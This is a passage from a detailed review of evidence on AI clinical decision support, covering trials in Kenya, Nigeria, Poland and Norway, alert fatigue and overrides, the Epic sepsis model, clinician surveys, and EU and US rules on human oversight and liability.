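| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

Patients in the AI group do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them attend the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis mostly compares patients within the same clinic, so it shows a benefit that doesn't appear in the totals. The same thing can happen if a few officers in one group see many patients and have unusually high failure rates.

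The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is uncertain. It is based on only 196 failures among the patients of 103 officers, and its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but they are not independent because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

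News coverage can easily obscure this uncertainty. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), republished from NPR, correctly states that the result was not statistically significant, but describes it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, even though the AI Consult group had eight more failures than the other group.

### What officers did with a thousand red warnings

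Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%. They judged 4.2% to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and were neutral about the rest.

The physicians then looked at what the officer had done and whether it was justified. The last column comes from a diagram in the paper.

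| Officer's response to the advice | Warnings | Response not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 (19.5%) | 15 (8%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 (57.3%) | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 (23.2%) | 214 (92%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 716 (71.6%) |

Officers rejected the advice outright in less than a third of the choices that the physicians considered unjustified. In most of the others, they followed it only partly. Suppose a red warning told an officer to examine the legs of the woman with chest pain and refer her for a scan. If the officer examined her and found the swelling but sent her home with painkillers, she would still have an untreated clot.

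This is the clearest evidence of under-reliance with real patients. If the officers had followed every warning, they would have acted on about 42 pieces of doubtful advice in 1,000. Instead, they made 716 choices that the physicians could not justify. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one piece of dangerous advice could do more harm than many incomplete responses, but the gap is very large. The experiments with planted errors would suggest the opposite result.

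Some of these responses were probably more reasonable than they looked. An officer may have done what the warning advised without recording it, or the patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it. Some warnings also did not fit the patient's condition. In the 2025 study, one officer complained about getting a red warning for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient vomited everything and could not keep medicine down.

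Officers also had little time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. Following a warning that calls for a fuller history, another examination and a test could take up most of a visit. Njeri found the recommendations helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. Correct advice may still not seem worth the time it takes, and a physician reviewing the notes later may not recognise this.

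### Why better notes need not mean fewer failures

The same physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial, and those from the AI Consult group were clearly better. The odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as great for the treatment plan. Despite these improvements, treatment failures changed little, if at all.

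Much of the explanation is that most patients recover anyway. Co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses seen in primary care clear up with little or no treatment. The 2025 study implies that AI Consult prevented a diagnostic error in about 55 of every 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the software would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.7%.

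The trial was far too small to detect such a change. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%. On their assumptions about clustering and loss to follow-up, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.7% would take roughly 100,000 patients. Their own estimate is that a trial would need more than 100,000 to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and organisation required.

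Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow warning about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and she heard an abnormal sound. A specialist then diagnosed a congenital heart defect. Without the warning, she said, he would have gone home. His cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial using this outcome measure would have counted the visit as a success. It would also miss the benefit of detecting high blood pressure, which usually does its damage over years.

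Outcomes that depend on what patients do next can make bad treatment look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A patient who expects an antibiotic for a cold may be satisfied with an unnecessary one and look for one elsewhere if the officer refuses. If AI Consult made officers refuse more often, some patients would have sought further care without having been harmed.

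Warnings also can't help if nobody acts on them, as two deaths during the 2025 study illustrate. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing an officer in the comparison group. AI Consult had produced several red warnings recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from the officer. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer did have access to AI Consult. Several red warnings recommended oxygen, but the software did not yet display them reliably, so the officer may never have seen them. Penda's reviewers thought that following the warnings might have prevented both deaths. These cases show what a warning could achieve, but two are too few to estimate how often warnings prevent harm.

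Finally, the notes may have improved more than the care. AI Consult prompts officers to record more, and by the end of the 2025 study their notes were about a fifth longer than the comparison group's. A physician who sees only the notes can't easily tell whether an officer examined the patient more thoroughly or just described the examination more fully. Some of the trial's other measures depended less on how well an officer wrote, and these barely differed between the groups. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI Consult and 79% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with AI Consult and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

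### Physicians who examined the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, tested directly whether better notes mean better care at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients themselves, and judged the draft and final plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians later judged some of the plans from the notes alone.

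The academics preferred the plans made with the model's help, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. After feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more of these conditions.

The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients after seeing the model's advice, and said they were very satisfied with it. Abaluck and colleagues therefore found that workers in these clinics often deferred to the model, but with little benefit. A likely explanation is that the model, like the academics, had only the notes to go on. If a worker recorded a symptom wrongly or missed one, the model could suggest a plan that suited the notes but not the patient, and a reviewer with the same notes would approve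 of it.

The Nigerian result makes the red warnings in Nairobi harder to interpret. The physicians who called 716 responses unjustified had not examined the patients either. Some of the officers, who had examined them, may have had good reasons for doing less than the warning advised. The Nigerian result does not show that they had good reasons, since the clinics, workers and software were different. But it is a reason not to assume that patients would have done much better if officers had followed every warning.

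### Other trials up to late 2026

Reviews published in October 2026 add little evidence of benefit to patients in primary care. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) covers studies published from 2011 to 2025, so it could not include the Kenyan trial. According to Yesil's summary, *Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* (2026), the review appraised ten studies. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither found a benefit. In one, on muscle and joint problems, patients' physical function was better with usual care. Most of the ten studies evaluated software for a single condition, so they provide little evidence about programs that suggest diagnoses for any patient.

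*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* is broader, covering 54 randomised trials of many kinds of medical AI, and its results look more favourable. About three-quarters of the trials reported results in a positive direction, including ten of the 14 on prediction or decision support. But a small improvement in record-keeping counts the same in these totals as a large improvement in health. In one of the trials without a clear benefit, software found many more diagnoses that seemed to be missing from patients' records than standard practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

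TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that supervising clinicians in the clinic study of Google's AMIE never had to stop any of the 98 conversations for safety, though they clarified medical points in five. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it helped anyone recover faster or avoid harm.

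## Records of systems in use and surveys of clinicians

Hospital computers log every warning and every response to it, often for years and with no researcher present. These logs reveal habits that a short experiment can miss, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell what the software changed.

### How often clinicians dismiss alerts

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it and keeping to the original plan. Much of the evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations.

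*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 5.1 million prescriptions at two Saudi hospitals. The software produced 4.4 million alerts, and clinicians overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, it produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

Override rates are lower in some other places. According to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors in an academic emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode a smaller share for the most severely ill patients (57.1%) than for the least ill (68.6%), which suggests they were not dismissing every alert by reflex.

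Overriding an alert can be good practice. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a sign of inattention or unsafe care, since the alert may repeat an earlier one or concern an exception the clinician already knows about. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 59.6% of the time. The reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to one high reading, provided they then repeat it.

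Finding out how many overrides are justified requires reading the patients' records. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers did this for 382 prescribing alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 200 of the alerts. Even if these included all 28 relevant ones, the other 172 overrides (86%) dismissed irrelevant alerts. Of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override, at least 154 were also irrelevant, so going along with an alert does not prove good judgement either. These proportions are probably worse than usual, because the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override.

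A few bad overrides can still do serious harm. Reviewers who examined 307 of the Saudi alerts most often faulted overrides of drug allergy warnings, where a mistake can cause anaphylactic shock. In Nairobi, where nearly all the red warnings were sound, physicians considered most of the officers' departures from them unjustified. An override rate therefore means little unless someone has checked the quality of the alerts.

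### Why false alarms make people ignore true ones

If a condition is rarer than embolism, false alarms can outnumber true ones even more heavily than in the earlier example. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 emergency patients with chest pain have an aortic dissection, and that a program flags 95% of those who have one and 5% of those who don't. In 10,000 patients the result would be:

| | Dissection | No dissection | Total |
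|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |

Only 19 of the 518 alerts (3.7%) are true. There is a 47% chance that the first 20 alerts a doctor sees are all false, and in that case she can dismiss all 20 without harming anyone. If she keeps dismissing alerts, she will be right 96% of the time, but the program will no longer help her catch the dissections she didn't suspect herself.

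The alert still raises the probability of dissection from 0.2% to 3.7%, which for such a deadly condition justifies at least asking whether the pain began suddenly and spread to the back. A doctor who dismisses the alert without asking will usually be right that the patient has no dissection, but she has still made a poor decision. Reviewers who judge overrides only by patient outcomes would miss this.

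Clinicians who receive too many such warnings develop alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding becomes a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true alerts among the false ones. This also happens outside prescribing. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from ward monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and sometimes deliberately switched them off.

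It is harder to show that the number of alerts is the cause. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time.

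Clinicians can also dismiss a correct and important alert because it arrives at the wrong moment. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one specific purpose and getting an alert to update the resuscitation status instead.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, a US maker of electronic record systems, sold a model that warned of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Sánchez summarises the 2021 evaluation that followed, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to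 a random patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would give 50%.

These figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged about 22 of those patients, missed the other 44, and flagged about 159 patients without sepsis. Clinicians would have lost little by ignoring the alerts, but they could have missed two-thirds of the cases if they had taken the absence of an alert as reassurance.

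Hospitals had used the model routinely without recognising how poorly it performed. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a model's accuracy across a whole population. A doctor may remember the false alarms, but she has no list of the patients the model missed.

Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records, so the 2021 results do not show how well the current model performs. According to Sánchez, prospective evaluations of systems already in use still appear to be uncommon.

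### Mammography software, old and new

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms spread even more widely before its value was known. US regulators approved the first such program in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for the use of this software, and within about a decade US radiologists were using it for most screening mammograms. Later comparisons of hundreds of thousands of women's records found that radiologists detected no more cancers with the software than without it.

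Newer software did much better in a randomised trial. MASAI assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez's summary, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so there is no sign that the lighter workload led to more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

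MASAI does not contradict the experiments in which false advice misled mammogram readers, since its software may simply have been wrong much less often.

### Colonoscopy without the software

Deskilling means losing one's own ability after working with automated help. The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

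The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

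Other explanations are possible. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months.

The study may overstate the rise in workload because it counted only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres gave the free appointments to diagnostic patients from the waiting list, so some of the increase probably replaced screening work. A change in the kind of patient seems a more serious problem, because patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers also did not know why more than a third of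 all patients had been referred.

Two other results suggest that something besides deskilling contributed to the fall. With the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the software should have made up for much of it. However, this difference was not statistically significant, and the endoscopists may have become less attentive when the software was on. The fall in unaided detection was also very uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's fall could easily be due to chance. Unusually high rates like the women's tend to fall back towards the average even without a loss of skill, although the best performers would also have the most skill to lose.

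In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" as another explanation for the fall. When software reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the ability to work unaided, for example with scheduled periods without AI. This may explain the fall, but it doesn't help patients whose adenomas are missed when the software is off. In their published reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

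A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
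|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The odds ratio for finding a polyp after the software was removed, compared with before it was introduced, was 0.93 for the experienced group (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the less experienced group (0.79 to 1.34). The adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69, which is below both intervals.

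However, the trial differed from the Polish study. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so any loss of skill may have faded by the time it was measured. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed in Poland, so the missing adenomas there may have been mostly small ones that the Norwegian trial would not have counted. The less experienced endoscopists also had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, which could hide a loss of skill, so the results for the experienced group are more useful.

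Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. Early use may even help trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had used AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. Overall, the evidence makes a large and lasting loss of colonoscopy skill unlikely, but a smaller or temporary loss remains possible.

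All of these studies concern spotting something on a screen. They can't show whether doctors who routinely ask an LLM for a differential get worse at producing their own.

Some health leaders doubt that a loss of skill would matter for long. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that, years later, they no longer need to. The comparison fits diagnosis only if nobody relies on the doctor to catch the machine's mistakes, because a doctor who checks the software's list must be able to judge for herself what belongs on it.

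### What clinicians say about their own use

Surveys in 2026 show that use of AI has risen steeply, but they provide much less evidence about its use for diagnosis. The most quoted figure on deskilling, 74%, comes from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Over four days in March, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in the United States, who were recruited through online panels, according to Wolters Kluwer. Among doctors, 74% used generative AI at work at least weekly, up from 38% a year earlier, and 38% used it several times a day, up from 10%.

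In the survey, 41% of doctors said they used AI for "diagnosis support or checking drug interactions", the closest category to diagnosis. Some of them may only check interactions, so the survey does not show how many doctors use AI to diagnose. More doctors (54%) used AI to summarise medical literature or analyse data.

Summarising research was also the most common use in the American Medical Association's survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, according to O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026). The overall rate of use depends on the wording. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) describes the 81% as physicians whose organisation uses AI in some way, and reports that 72% have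 at least one known use of their own.

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 74% of clinicians (77% of doctors and 70% of nurses) were concerned about deskilling, as were 68% of patients. The question shown in the report's chart was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", but the accompanying text describes the 74% as clinicians who expect deskilling to be one of the greatest risks of over-reliance, which is a much stronger claim. Neither is evidence that anyone has lost a skill. With 355 clinicians, the margin of error would be about five percentage points even in a random sample. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in clinicians' caution, because it sells UpToDate, a reference work that doctors use to check machine-generated answers.

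As in the experiment with nurses, reported trust is a poor guide to behaviour. About seven in ten of the 519 clinicians in epocrates' *Survey* (2026) use AI at work, yet most do not trust its output. The survey can't show whether they reject the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

Clinicians may also overestimate how well they check AI output. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 73% of clinicians are at least somewhat confident that they can tell whether an answer is clinically valid without consulting another source, and that 77% say they verify AI output. The survey didn't test either claim. A doctor who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that she verifies, and she may skip the wrong answers that look plausible.

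Reports of alert fatigue can mislead in the same way. Some hospital clinicians interviewed in 2026 felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on the alerts. A hospital that only asked staff how tiring the alerts were might conclude that its system was working well, when it could have seen from the log that nobody was reading them.

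## Legal rules and liability for the final decision

Most laws on medical software rely on a human to catch its mistakes, but they differ in what they require of that person. A strict rule requires a clinician to judge the case for herself, while a weak one only requires someone with a licence to approve the output, whether or not they have thought about it.

### European rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most AI medical devices (European Commission, *Article 14*). Manufacturers must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware that they may over-rely on it (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse its output in any situation. Another article requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training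 and authority.

These provisions allow a doctor to use her own judgement, but they don't require her to form a view before she reads the machine's or to record why she agreed with it. Suppose software wrongly reported that the woman with chest pain had a muscle strain. A warning about over-reliance and a working "reject" button would probably do much to meet the Act's requirements, even if the doctor accepted the answer without reading the case. Making doctors aware of over-reliance is also a weak defence, since 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on manufacturers, although the bias also depends on where and how people work.

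Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not require this for diagnoses. It also mentions only over-reliance, whereas the physicians who reviewed red warnings in Nairobi mostly faulted clinicians for not following sound advice.

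The AI Act's high-risk rules do not bind medical software yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amending law of July 2026 that postponed them. According to the European Parliament's summary, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed making medical device law the main framework for AI-enabled medical devices, which could change how the AI Act applies to them.

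Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but these are narrower when the decision uses health data. People subject to an automated decision under the contract or consent exception can demand human intervention and contest the result.

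Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidelines from European data protection authorities say that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision oversees it in a meaningful way, so a doctor's click of approval would not be enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A hospital that almost always acted on a program's output might be in a similar position, although it is uncertain how far a ruling about loans extends to medicine. Clinicians have good reason to follow a very accurate program nearly every time, but under this reasoning, doing so makes their decisions look more automated.

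### The American test of independent review

US law uses the clinician's judgement to decide which software needs regulating at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains them:

- The program doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram trace.
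- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

A program that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can meet all four. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable" and the clinician reviews and finalises the result. But this relies on the program's own estimate of whether the alternatives are improbable. If that estimate is wrong for the woman with chest pain and the program shows only "muscle strain", the doctor sees no other diagnosis that might make her doubt it.

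To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the program. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. This second recommendation is probably more useful at the bedside. A summary of clinical studies tells the doctor little about one patient, whereas a note that nobody has entered an examination of the legs tells her what to do next. Neither recommendation solves the problem that a language model's written reasons may not show how it reached its answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the guidance for its silence on AI. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, and it had received hundreds of comments by November, as Reuter (2026)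 reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA's guidance bases this partly on automation bias, which it says is stronger when people must act urgently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the evidence for this view thin, and the experiments on clinicians have barely tested time pressure. Covington adds that the FDA has never defined "time critical". A program that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains a device, so one that assesses chest pain in an emergency department probably does too. A similar program for patients who have been tired for months may be exempt.

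Under the test, the software must let clinicians review its reasoning, but nobody has to find out whether they do. Experiments suggest that many clinicians follow wrong advice even when they have time to question it. The exemption therefore relies on a human check of uncertain quality, and it also removes the FDA's check before sale.

### Insurers and the human reviewer

Insurers also use software when deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

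This comes closer than Article 14 to requiring a judgement, because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. It is still hard to enforce, since a refusal looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the file or approved the software's answer without reading it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna, who formally made each decision, had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system sped up payment for routine claims.

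A pilot in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, has raised the same question about human review. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the pilot, which began in January 2026 and is due to last six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

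CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the safeguards. The complaints in the right-hand column and the 72-hour target come from Knowles (2026), *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*.

| | What the rules provide | What patients and doctors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Who refuses | A licensed clinician must review every refusal | Keith Magnuson, 83, learned after a third refusal of a steroid injection that AI had made the decision |
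| Speed | An answer within 72 hours | Some patients have waited four weeks or longer |
| Explanation | Doctors can discuss each resubmitted request with a clinician | Some companies were hard to reach or struggled to explain a refusal |
| Second chances | Doctors can resubmit a request any number of times | Practices face extra paperwork and call patients back for more appointments |

Both columns could be accurate. A clinician may have confirmed all three refusals Magnuson received without his seeing any sign of it, and his account doesn't show whether anybody read his file. CMS says the review is meant "to confirm" that a request fails the coverage criteria. Its listed safeguards don't set a minimum time per case or require the reviewer to read the request before seeing the software's answer.

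Money may also influence the reviewer. The companies earn a share of the savings from the treatments they refuse. CMS tries to offset this with audits and lower payments for inaccurate or late decisions, and a company earns nothing if an appeal overturns its refusal. But if the patient does not appeal, the company can keep its payment for a wrong refusal unless an audit finds the mistake. The reviewer therefore works for a business that gains when he or she agrees with a refusal, and none of the experiments on automation bias tested the effect of that incentive.

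### Decisions the law already lets software make

US regulators have also allowed software to act without a clinician approving each decision. On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, which gives insulin dosing instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the method of adjustment. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software calculates the next instruction. For example, a clinician might set the dose to rise by two units whenever fasting glucose averages more than 130 mg/dL over three days, up to a maximum of 40 units.

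According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc's maker describes it as the first cleared device in which patients converse with an LLM. A fixed calculation still determines the dose. The FDA has approved a list of changes that the company may make without a new application, all of which must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

Here the law does ensure that a clinician exercises judgement, but she does so in advance, by setting a plan for the patient that the software applies day by day. The arrangement depends on her foresight, because the software won't detect a change in the patient's life that neither the plan nor the safety rules cover. The FDA reviewed software tests and studies of whether people could use the product safely, but its summary lists no clinical studies.

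Utah has waived its prescribing laws for selected companies. Since early 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has assessed requests to renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. Human review is due to shrink in stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go out and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

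TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports results from the first five months, when a physician reviewed every decision. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. At these rates, removing the review would send about 65 prescriptions per 1,000 requests straight to a pharmacy when a physician would have wanted more information first.

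The consequences of the disagreements may be small. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents after about three months, and that Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. But the 91% may overstate the system's reliability, because the physicians judged its recommendations using the information it had gathered and could have missed anything it failed to ask about.

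The state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April. As KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports, officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That argument will no longer apply once the review shrinks, which is the purpose of the pilot. In July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)

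A second Utah pilot covers new prescriptions. Since October, software from Nolla Health has scanned patients' faces and prescribed creams and gels for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. A 10% sample would catch roughly one bad prescription in ten, possibly weeks after the patient started using it. That may be acceptable for a cream whose likeliest side effects are redness and peeling. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it.

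It is also unclear which authority is responsible for these systems. Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of medical practice, which the states regulate. However, the FDA's guidance classes software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. In January the agency declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its purview, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

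### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the machine

Regulation mostly leaves open who pays when a patient suffers harm. In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor failed to do what a reasonably competent doctor would have done (the standard of care) and that this caused the harm. If the case goes to trial, a jury may have to decide whether a competent doctor would have followed the software.

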